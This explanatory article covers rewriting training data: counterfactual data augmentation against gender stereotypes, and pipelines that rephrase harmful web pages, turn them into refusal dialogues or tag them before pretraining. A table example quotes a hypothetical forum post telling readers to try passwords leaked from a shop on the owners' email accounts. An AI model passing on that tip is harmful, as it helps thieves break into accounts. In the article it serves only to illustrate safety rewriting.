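# What rewriting training data to remove bias teaches about rewriting data for safety

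## Bias, harm and the rewriting of training text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples, its training corpus. It learns patterns in the corpus whether or not anyone wants them, so some developers change the corpus itself. Rewriting a training text means replacing it with a changed version, or adding the changed version beside the original, rather than deleting it. Since about 2018, researchers have rewritten text to keep models from learning stereotypes, mostly about gender. Since 2025, they have used similar methods to turn harmful web pages into safer text before a model trains on them. The two kinds of rewriting are worth studying together because the work on stereotypes has a documented record of failures.

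### How a model learns an association

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Suppose that sentences beginning "The carpenter was late because" go on with "he" nine times in ten and with "she" once. If the model gives "he" the probability *q* and "she" the remainder, its average penalty is

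−0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest at *q* = 0.9. The best prediction, by the standard the training applies, copies the skew exactly. None of the ten sentences has to be false or hostile for this to happen.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced this kind of skew from a real corpus into a model. They used Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often gendered words such as "he" and "she" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Female words were more frequent for only 28 occupations. The researchers then gave the model openings that mentioned an occupation but no gender, and counted the gendered words in about a million continuations. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in the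 corpus and 35 points from one in the model's continuations. The corpus figure comes from sentences and the model figure from whole responses, so the match between the two patterns is stronger evidence than the ten-point increase.

All of this happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. OLMo 7B was pretrained on 2.46 trillion tokens. A pretrained model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset to prepare the model for a task or change how it behaves. For example, developers can train a model on a few hundred thousand sample conversations so that it learns to answer questions and to decline some of them. They often run several fine-tuning stages in sequence.

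Fine-tuning did not undo the job stereotypes that OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family, learned in pretraining. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of the model write short life stories of workers whose gender the prompt left open. Every later stage raised the odds of a female character, in the end to 3.14 times those of the base model, but carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. Simple word counts do not explain the whole shift, because the first fine-tuning dataset held only 7.7% more female than male words, and its mentions of the occupations leaned male.

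### Five treatments for an unwanted text

Text is unwanted for different reasons in the two fields. "The nurse finished her shift" does no harm alone, but a dataset with many such sentences and few about male nurses carries a stereotype. Harmful text is usually objectionable one document at a time. It includes toxic text, meaning rude, hateful or demeaning language, and instructions for fraud or violence. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of web and other text, and 5.5% of the tokens were in documents that scored 3 or more on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).

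A developer who finds such a text can do one of five things with it.

| Treatment | "The nurse finished her shift." | A post insulting a religious group |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The sentence stays as it is | The post stays as it is |
| Delete | The sentence leaves the corpus | The post leaves the corpus |
| Label | A tag marks the sentence as female | A tag marks the post as harmful |
| Add a counterpart | "The nurse finished his shift." joins it | A comment on what is wrong with the post joins it |
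| Replace | "The nurse finished the shift." takes its place | An account of the prejudice, without the insults, takes its place |

The usual treatment for harmful text is to delete it, or filter it out, and this works well for some purposes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and it kept its useful abilities. A rewrite that preserved the facts would have defeated the purpose. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), however, filtering seems to give lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

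Filters also remove more than their makers intend. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and ran seven filters over samples of web text to see which named people they removed. A widely used list of bad words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers showed a similar pattern at lower rates. But filters that select for quality removed far more text and a larger share of mentions of men, so which gender loses more mentions depends on the filter.

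Keeping some toxic text in the training data may even help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, that ranged from 0 to 25%. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output but were also better at recognising toxicity. When the researchers then steered the models away from toxic output by shifting their internal activity, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan text produced less toxic output than those trained with none. Their explanation is that a model with a clear internal concept of toxicity is easier to correct. They warn against using a share as high as 25%.

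Labelling keeps the text and adds a marker of what kind of text it is. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) describe a version for machine translation, in which a tag gives the speaker's gender so that "happy" in "I'm happy" can be translated into French as *heureux* or *heureuse*. Safety researchers insert a special token into harmful passages. When the trained model generates text, software can discard any continuation that makes that token highly probable.

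The main method for countering gender stereotypes is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. Minder and colleagues add a looser kind of counterpart to harmful documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. They keep the original document and insert a short first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, in which an imagined assistant judges what it has just read. This is a borderline case of rewriting because it adds new text without changing the original.

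Replacing the text is the strongest intervention, since the model never sees the original. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a language model to rewrite hateful statements so that the cleaned corpus can directly replace the old one. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) do this at the scale of a pretraining corpus in *Safety Pretraining*.

Deletion takes less work than rewriting, but it can discard useful information. To balance the ten carpenter sentences by deletion, a developer would have to throw away eight of the nine that say "he", and with them most of the corpus's information about carpenters. Adding swapped copies gives ten sentences with "he" and ten with "she", and discards nothing. For harmful text, the usual argument is that deletion removes the information along with the harm. A page that glorifies a massacre, for example, may also be where a model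 could learn that the massacre took place.

Another argument is that a model trained only on safe text may handle harmful requests worse. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. Others were also trained on rephrased versions of harmful pages and on dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of them. This is decent evidence that deleting harmful text is not enough. It is weaker evidence for rephrasing, because the models given rephrased pages also saw the refusal dialogues, which may explain much of the difference.

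### How researchers measure the result

Intrinsic bias is bias in a pretrained model's representations or word predictions, before anyone puts the model to a task. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and if the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", that is intrinsic bias. Extrinsic bias shows in what a model does on a task, as when a program that screens job applications ranks the same résumé lower under a woman's name. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, give both the same form. Take two inputs that differ only in the group they mention, apply a measure *E* to each, and call the model biased if

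|*E*(first) − *E*(second)| > ε,

where ε is the gap one is prepared to tolerate, ideally zero. For intrinsic bias *E* applies to the representations, for extrinsic bias to the outputs. The two can come apart. Thaler and colleagues point to earlier findings that intrinsic measures may correlate poorly with behaviour on tasks, so an improvement in one is no guarantee of an improvement in the other.

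A classifier gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a common convention treats anything above 0.5 as toxic. To score a model, researchers have it continue a set of prompts. Shao and colleagues draw 25 continuations per prompt and report the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. For GPT2-XL, an older model, that share was 0.54 before any treatment, on the kinds of hate speech they set out to remove. The score reflects the classifier's errors, which matters here because the same classifier also helped choose the rewrites.

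Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. A model that writes working malware for 12 of 100 people who ask has an ASR of 12%. Studies count successes differently. Sam and colleagues average over five sampled answers, whereas Minder and colleagues, for most of their tests, count an attack as successful if any one of five answers is harmful. If a model complied one time in ten, independently on each try, the first rule would give 10% and the second 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Rates from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable.

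These measures mostly assess a model from the outside. To find out what information a model holds internally, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representations. In the 4chan experiment, for example, Li, Chen and their co-authors fed the model 8,960 statements that people had marked as toxic or not, and recorded the activity of each attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of a text). For each head, they trained a simple linear classifier on the recorded activity for four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest. High accuracy on the unseen fifth shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but not that the model uses it.

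Bias and safety researchers tend to want opposite results from a probe. If someone is trying to remove gender from a model, it is a bad sign when a probe can still recover it. Sam and colleagues take it as a good sign when a probe cleanly separates safe from harmful text, because a model can hardly avoid harmful text that it cannot distinguish from safe text.

### What can go wrong

Studies of bias report three ways that rewriting can fail, and a fourth matters when a language model does the rewriting.

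- Surface fixes: the marked words change, but other patterns remain from which a model can infer what the rewriting meant to hide, as it can infer gender from a first name.
- Lost information: the new text omits or falsifies something that the original had right.
- Return after further training: the unwanted behaviour comes back when someone fine-tunes the model, sometimes on data that have nothing to do with it.
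- Traces of the rewriter: the rewriting model's habits of phrasing, its mistakes and its own biases enter the corpus, and the next model learns them.

It is unclear which of these four failures a developer should expect when a language model rephrases harmful pretraining text. CDA swaps single words from a fixed list and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, while a language model may change a page's vocabulary, structure, tone and purpose all at once. These broader changes could remove patterns that a word swap leaves behind, but they also give the model many more chances to drop a fact or impose a style.

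## How counterfactual rewriting works and what it changes

Counterfactual data augmentation received its name and its formal definition from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. Let *D* be a dataset of texts *x*, each with a correct answer *y*. An intervention *c* is a rule that turns a text into its counterpart. The augmented dataset is

*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}.

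The copy keeps the original answer. If the task is to decide whom a pronoun refers to, "The doctor ran because he is late" and "The doctor ran because she is late" both enter the training data with the answer "the doctor", so using the pronoun's gender doesn't help a model predict the answer. A language model has no separate answer *y*, so the method instead changes how often words appear together. In the carpenter example, this moves the best predicted probability of "he" from 0.9 to 0.5.

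### From word list to swapped sentence

Counterfactual rewriting starts with a list of word pairs, which Lu and colleagues chose by hand. Most of their hundred-odd pairs differ only in gender (he and she, uncle and aunt, widower and widow), but a few, such as governor and matron, differ in more than gender. The simplest intervention, which they call naive, replaces every occurrence of a listed word with its partner.

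The naive swap breaks some sentences, so the program adds two rules. "Him" and "his" both become "her", but "her" has to become "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "her coat". The program chooses between them using a part-of-speech tag, which marks a word's grammatical role. Swapping "Queen Elizabeth" would also produce "King Elizabeth", so the program leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. It finds these cases through coreference resolution, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing.

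Lu and colleagues tested the careful swap on a system that resolves coreference. They measured bias as the absolute difference between how strongly the system linked an occupation to "he" and to "she", averaged over occupations. The swap reduced this bias from 3.00 to 1.03 and left the system's accuracy score almost unchanged (67.2 before, 67.4 after). In a small language model, the careful swap cut the bias measure from 0.054 to 0.029, and the naive swap cut it to 0.008. Neither swap made the model much worse at predicting unseen text.

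The cruder method removed more bias, probably because the exception for names leaves many gendered sentences unchanged. The test also favoured the naive swap, since the researchers had used the same swap to build the test sentences, and they expected it to do well.

The study also tested an alternative to counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) that leaves the text unchanged and removes the gender component from the model's word vectors. This also reduced bias in the language model, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 83 to 1,128. With CDA, perplexity never exceeded 84.1.

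### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 sentences about nurses, 60 contain a pronoun and 40 identify the nurse only by first name. In each group, 90% of the sentences are about women. The list of words to swap contains pronouns but no names. In two-sided CDA, the developer trains on both the originals and the copies. Sentences without a listed word are copied unchanged.

| Sentences | About women | About men | Share about women |
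|---|---|---|---|
| Before: with a pronoun | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Before: first name only | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| After: with a pronoun | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| After: first name only | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| After: all | 132 | 68 | 66% |

The corpus now has 200 sentences and 66% of them are about women. All of the remaining imbalance sits in the names. In general, if a share *p* of the sentences contain listed words and the original skew is *s*, the new skew is

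0.5*p* + *s*(1 − *p*),

which here is 0.30 + 0.36. The careful version of the swap lowers *p*. If 30 of the 60 pronoun sentences also name the nurse, the program leaves those alone as well, and the share about women is 78%.

Leaving out the identical copies would improve the overall balance: 60% of the 160 remaining sentences would be about women. But the sentences that indicate gender only by a first name would still be 90% about women, so the data would link nurses to names like "Maria" rather than "James" as strongly as before.

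### What CDA changed in BERT Large

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on BERT Large, a 334-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They pretrained it from scratch on English Wikipedia with two-sided CDA. BERT is now outdated, but the researchers applied five measures to the same model, and the differences between their results are informative.

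For the similarity measure, they fine-tuned the model to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. They then paired, for example, "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking". A model that ignores gender gives both pairs the same rating. The measure is the correlation, across occupations, between the difference in ratings and the share of women in the occupation according to US labour statistics, and its ideal value is zero.

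The coreference measure has the same form. Each test sentence mentions two people, one of them identified by occupation, and a pronoun that could refer to either. The researchers correlated the model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation with the share of workers in that occupation who are women.

The biographies come from the web, and the model has to name each person's profession. For each profession, the gap is the share of women the model classifies correctly minus the share of men it classifies correctly. The measure is the slope of the line relating this gap to the percentage of women in the profession. At a slope of 0.29, a profession with ten percentage points more women has a gap about three points more in women's favour.

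The last two measures need no fine-tuning. The model fills the blank in templates such as "Maria studied [blank] at college", and the researchers take its three most probable words. They count the words that appear significantly more often for one gender and average the counts over templates. The templates start with gendered nouns such as "the poetess" in one measure and first names such as "Maria" in the other.

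| Measure | Before CDA | After CDA |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Coreference (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blanks, listed terms (gendered words per template) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Blanks, first names (gendered words per template) | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Accuracy on the three tasks hardly moved. It fell from 0.93 to 0.92 on coreference and stayed the same on the other two.

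The two large improvements were on tests that use words such as "man", "woman" and "poetess", the kind of word the rewriting had swapped. When the same templates used names instead, the model's choices stayed almost as gendered as before, as the nurse example would suggest. Webster and colleagues connect this to their word list, which did not cover names.

Some of these results are uncertain. The similarity result is an average over five fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 0.21, so individual models could still show a clear correlation in either direction. The change on biographies is within the noise, and the researchers found errors in that dataset's labels. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other four measures. But to be equally accurate on biographies of men and women, a model may need to know that people describe them differently.

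ALBERT Large, a related model with far fewer parameters, showed the same pattern. Similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.20 and coreference from 0.50 to 0.12. But the slope for biographies rose from 0.36 to 0.38, and the count for names rose from 3.1 to 3.7.

The researchers also tried dropout, which needs no word list. It switches off random parts of a network during training, making it harder for the model to rely on any single association. Increasing dropout in BERT Large cut the count for names from 3.4 to 0.7, which CDA had failed to do, but coreference accuracy fell to 0.88. In ALBERT, increasing dropout did not help with names.

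### Does the effect spread to words outside the list?

No list of words to swap is complete, so it matters whether swapping some words also weakens the associations of words that weren't swapped. To test this, Webster and colleagues swapped only names beginning with A to M, then measured the model on names beginning with N to Z. They continued pretraining a version of BERT Large in three ways, replacing names with ones of the same gender, the opposite gender, or a gender chosen at random.

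| Gendered words per template | Untreated | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M (swapped) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z (not swapped) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns (not swapped) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacement, the count fell by about two thirds for the swapped names and by a fifth for the others. Webster and colleagues find this encouraging and suggest that the training weakens the link between a context and the concept of gender, not just its links to particular names.

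That may be right, but the same-gender column is a reason for some caution. Replacing Anna with Julia doesn't change the balance between men and women, yet it lowered the count for A–M names as much as an opposite-gender swap did. So part of the drop must come from something else, perhaps the extra training or weaker associations between individual names and their contexts. The spread to unlisted words appears real but modest, and it depends on how the replacements are chosen.

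The same researchers found that CDA can also overcorrect. In one-sided CDA, the developer takes a model that has already learned from the original text and trains it further on only the swapped sentences. This moved the correlations more than two-sided CDA did, but sometimes past zero, so that the model associated occupations with the opposite gender from the one in the original data. In the nurse example, 6 of the 60 swapped pronoun sentences refer to women and 54 to men. A model that trains on them long enough learns a skew as strong as the original in the opposite direction, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment. Lu and colleagues had seen a similar reversal when they combined CDA with editing word vectors after training.

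### Substitution and the swapping of names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, had already proposed a remedy for the gap in the list. They object that the careful version of CDA can make bias worse by leaving sentences with names unchanged. In a text where Tom is an executive and "he" refers to Tom, the program keeps "he" in the copy, so the corpus then contains the association between "he" and "executive" twice.

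They therefore swap the names as well, pairing each name with one that is similarly common and signals gender about as strongly. If the common name James always became the rare name Sybil, Sybil would appear mostly in contexts written about men and become a marker of them. Changing Taylor, a name both men and women have, to John would often replace a man with a man. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records, plotted each name by how many men and how many women have it, and used a standard matching algorithm to form the pairs that lie closest together overall. Software that recognises names in context distinguishes Rose the person from "rose" the flower.

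Their second change was to stop doubling the corpus. After CDA, almost every word occurs an even number of times and no word occurs exactly once, which never happens in natural text. Counterfactual data substitution instead gives each document a 50% chance of being replaced by its swapped version. Swapping whole documents keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences. Without name swapping, an average of 66 of the 100 nurse sentences are about women after substitution, the same share as with two-sided CDA but with half the text. With name swapping, the expected share is 50%.

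Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word vectors on each version of a corpus and measured how much closer words for mathematics were to male terms than words for art were. On Wikipedia, the effect size was 1.64 before treatment, 1.58 after plain CDA, and 1.05 after substitution with name swapping. On a corpus of news text, plain CDA reduced it from 1.32 to 0.67, and substitution with name swapping reduced it to −0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. Swapping names therefore helped in both corpora, and on Wikipedia the word list achieved very little without it. In a separate test of what remains after rewriting, name swapping also weakened the tendency of stereotyped words to cluster together.

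Even this longer list has limits. Some gendered words, such as "breastfeed", have no partner, and the pairs assume two genders. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also question pairs such as "manager" and "manageress", because pairing them treats "manager" as male when it has become neutral.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun is not enough. *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("the German engineer is very skilled") becomes *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, with four altered words. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, divide the task into four steps:

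1. Parse the sentence, so that each word has a dictionary form, a part of speech, a gender and number tag, and a grammatical link to another word.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that denotes a person.
3. Infer which other tags have to change with it.
4. Generate the form of each word that fits its new tag.

The third step rests on a probability model over all the tags *m* in the sentence:

Pr(*m*) ∝ ∏ φ(*mᵢ*) · ψ(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*).

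The product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. The factor ψ, which the model learns from parsed text, is large if the two tags fit together for that kind of link, as when an adjective agrees with its noun. The factor φ equals a constant above 1 if a word keeps its original tag and 1 otherwise, so the sentence changes no more than agreement requires. The most probable set of tags changes *el*, *alemán* and *experto* and leaves *es* unchanged.

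Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew text. They compared each model's log-probabilities for the masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer". The gap shrank by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For the engineer phrase in Spanish, the gap was 3.7 in the original model and 2.0 after the four-step method. Swapping the noun alone left the gap at about 3.9 and taught the model to prefer the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* to the correct masculine phrase. The method still misses some words. In *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), it may change only the first noun, because it has no information that both nouns refer to one person.

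### Rewriters that learn from examples

A fixed list also doesn't account for context. Later researchers trained models to do the rewriting. Their main difficulty was finding pairs of original and rewritten sentences to train on.

For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid 524 crowdworkers to write counterfactual rewrites. Over five months, they produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages, a dataset called PANDA. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are divided almost evenly between race or ethnicity and age. The rewriter model, which has 406 million parameters, takes a passage, a word in it and a target such as "man" or "Asian", and rewrites the passage so that everything referring to that person fits the target. Its output was closer to human rewrites than the output of two rule-based programs. The researchers deliberately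 left words such as "surgeon" and "pink" out of the words to be changed, because these are only statistically linked to a gender and the researchers wanted to break such links.

They then rewrote the entire training corpus of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, without enlarging it, and pretrained a new model called FairBERTa. On the full 160 gigabytes, the share of word-association tests that showed significant bias fell from 60.0% to 36.7%. Results on other measures were mixed. One was the share of paired descriptions of people, within a category such as gender, that the model treats significantly differently. For gender, this share fell from 36.1% to 19.9% with a tenth of the data but only from 40.6% to 35.7% with all of it, and for age it rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. Average accuracy on six language tasks did not fall. The rewriter changed one randomly chosen person or group in each 256-token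 passage, which left many gendered words unchanged.

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, built training pairs without paying human writers. A dictionary program with name swapping produced rough rewrites, then one language model found words that looked out of place and a second replaced them. A classifier removed rewrites whose gender had not changed. Tokpo and Calders then trained a rewriting model on the remaining pairs, with a penalty for any output that still read as the original gender. This model learned to change words missing from the dictionary, such as "himself" and some first names.

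The trained rewriter had little advantage over the dictionary in reducing bias. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers on biographies in which they had exaggerated the link between gender and profession. The gap in correct classifications between men and women was 0.105 with the original text, 0.045 with the dictionary's rewrites and 0.043 with the trained rewriter's. On a dataset of online comments, the dictionary did better (0.021 against 0.039). Cleaning the dictionary's output before training the rewriter made a large difference. A rewriter trained on the raw output left a gap of 0.097 on the biographies, hardly better than the original text.

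A follow-up, *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024), also removed the need for a handmade dictionary. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier learns to tell the two words' vectors apart, then picks out other words that fall clearly on one side. A second network rearranges each vector so that the information about gender occupies a few known positions. Replacing the values in those positions with the average for the other gender and converting the vector back gives the word's counterpart. From "she" and "he" alone, the method found pairs such as soprano and tenor, or sorority and fraternity. On biographies, the automatic dictionary reduced the gap from 0.133 to 0.057, almost as much as the handmade one, which reduced it to 0.055.

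### Rephrasing the swapped sentence

All these methods keep the rewritten text close to the original. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, change it more. After an ordinary swap, they have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each sentence with more context. They do this because they are concerned that fine-tuning on swapped sentences makes a model worse at language in general, since the swapped text is unlike its pretraining text.

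A filter then removes the 30% of rephrased sentences with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model to be fine-tuned is about a sentence. To calculate it, a program samples several rephrasings of the sentence, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A high value indicates that the sentence is ambiguous to the model. The remaining sentences become the fine-tuning data.

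The results below use two scores. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items on which a model prefers a stereotyped continuation to one that reverses the stereotype, so a score of 50 means it prefers each equally often. The language score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one.

| Model and treatment | Stereotype score | Language score |
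|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, rephrased CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, rephrased CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Rephrasing restored most of the language ability lost under ordinary CDA, but it reduced bias by only about one point more than ordinary CDA did. With BERT, the rephrased version beat ordinary CDA on one of three tasks that measure extrinsic bias and equalled it on the other two. It had no advantage on these tasks with GPT-2.

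The newest model that Parihar and colleagues tested was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Its stereotype score fell over the first 25 rounds of fine-tuning and then levelled off, and its language score was better than under ordinary CDA. T5, an older model, came close to an even stereotype score. The method therefore works on a more modern design, but they measured only intrinsic bias in these two models, so the study gives no evidence about how either model behaves on tasks. It also gives no evidence about models of the size that companies now deploy.

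### Where the reach of CDA ends

CDA reliably weakens the association between the words it replaces and the contexts in which they occur. It does so in word vectors, coreference systems and language models, and in several languages. Accuracy usually drops only slightly when CDA is part of pretraining or of training for a task. Parihar and colleagues report larger losses from fine-tuning a finished model on swapped text.

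The effect of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on anything beyond the words it swaps is much less certain. In BERT Large, bias associated with names barely changed until names were swapped too, and even then names outside the list benefited only slightly. On biographies, CDA roughly halved the gap between men and women when Tokpo and Calders rewrote the classifier's own training data, but it did not narrow the gap when Webster and colleagues rewrote only the pretraining text and then fine-tuned on unaltered biographies.

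A developer can estimate much of this in advance. The result depends mainly on *p*, the share of relevant sentences in which the rewriter finds something to change. If *p* is 0.6, a skew of 90% falls to 66%. A longer word list, name pairs or a trained rewriter can lower the skew further by raising *p*, but better grammar or smoother phrasing in the swapped sentences will not.

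## How harmful pretraining text is rewritten

Swapping gendered words works because the new sentence is as acceptable as the original. Nobody has to decide whether "The nurse finished her shift" or "The nurse finished his shift" is good or bad, and a second swap restores the original. The developer also knows what to aim for, because the corpus is balanced once it mentions male and female nurses equally often.

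A post that insults a religious group has no counterpart that would balance it. If a program added a copy that aimed the insult at another group, the corpus would contain two hostile posts instead of one. Turning the insult into praise would invent an opinion, and no ratio of insults to compliments makes a corpus safe. Whoever rewrites the post has to decide what is wrong with it and what is worth keeping.

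### Content, tone and frame

A rewriter can change the content, tone and frame of a harmful text. The content is what the text claims, reveals or teaches. The tone is its wording, including any insults and slurs. The frame is the text's purpose and its commentary on the content, for example whether it recommends a crime or warns against one. A hypothetical forum post mocks people who reuse passwords and explains how to exploit the habit.

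| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Idiots reuse their passwords. Take one leaked from a shop and try it on their email." |
| New tone | "Many people reuse their passwords. Take one leaked from a shop and try it on their email." |
| New content | "Idiots reuse their passwords." |
| New frame | "Thieves try passwords leaked from shops on their owners' email accounts, so reusing a password is dangerous." |

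Changing the tone removes the insult, but a toxicity classifier might then pass a text that still explains how to break into accounts. Changing the content removes those instructions but leaves the insult. Changing the frame turns advice for thieves into a warning for their victims, though a thief could still learn the trick from it.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, train a model to change only the tone of abusive comments, preserving the writer's stance and intent, so that a website can keep comments it would otherwise delete. The training rewards output that a classifier labels non-toxic and that stays close in meaning to the original.

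Removing toxicity from a comment conflicts with staying close to the original. In a comparison on 671 comments, one earlier system produced non-toxic text 95% of the time, but its rewrites averaged only 59 out of 100 for similarity to the original. Another system averaged 89 for similarity but produced non-toxic text 82% of the time. Human rewriters succeeded 96% of the time with an average similarity of 77, so they also had to depart somewhat from the original to remove the abuse.

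A hostile opinion rewritten in polite words is a success for a website whose operators want to protect free expression, but it may be a defect in training data because the model still learns the opinion.

### The Safety Pretraining pipeline

Maini and colleagues sort web pages by how harmful they are and treat each level differently. They reframe mildly harmful pages. They use the worst pages to create examples of good behaviour, keeping little of the original content.

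| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | The page stays as it is |
| 1–3 | From mild swearing to stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content and moderate violence | A language model rephrases the page |
| 4–5 | Slurs, encouragement of self-harm, calls to violence, instructions for crimes | A language model turns the page into a refusal dialogue, and the dialogue into a moral lesson |

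In the pipeline's first step, GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, scored a sample of web pages against a written rubric and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper models then scored the whole corpus: Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model, and a small classifier trained on the sample. Each page received the higher of its two scores.

Taking the higher score catches more harmful text, but it also flags more harmless text. Language models can be badly wrong at this task. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The final pair of scorers did better but still overrated some harmless pages, so the rephrasing step also changes some harmless text.

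For scores 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the page in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, or a conversation between a parent and a child. The intended audience is nearly always middle-school students. The prompts require the model to keep all the core ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.

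Maini and colleagues found these prompts by trial and error. When they asked for a summary with some context, the model often skipped critical details. When they asked for a disclaimer, the text was wordy and still left out key points. Asking for a script for a teacher to read aloud kept more of the facts. The resulting dataset has more than 100 billion tokens.

The pipeline rewrites pages that score 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request based on the page. The other speaker declines politely, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The pipeline replaces the speakers' labels with personal names or occupations to add variety.

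Llama then turns these dialogues into moral-education articles like those a school or an ethics blog might publish. Its instructions are to focus on the ethical principle rather than the particular request. Each article is two rewrites away from the original page, so it probably keeps little of the page's information.

The last step inserts the special token mentioned earlier, a harmfulness tag, at random positions in flagged text without rewriting the text. The tags amount to 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. When the trained model writes, the software drops the half of the draft continuations most likely to be followed by the tag and continues from the most probable of the rest.

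### How much of the improvement comes from rephrasing

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data to measure the effect of each step. They taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Benign fine-tuning like this can weaken safety training. They measured all the attack success rates (ASR) below after this stage.

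| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rephrased pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With tags and steered decoding as well | about 8% | about −12 |

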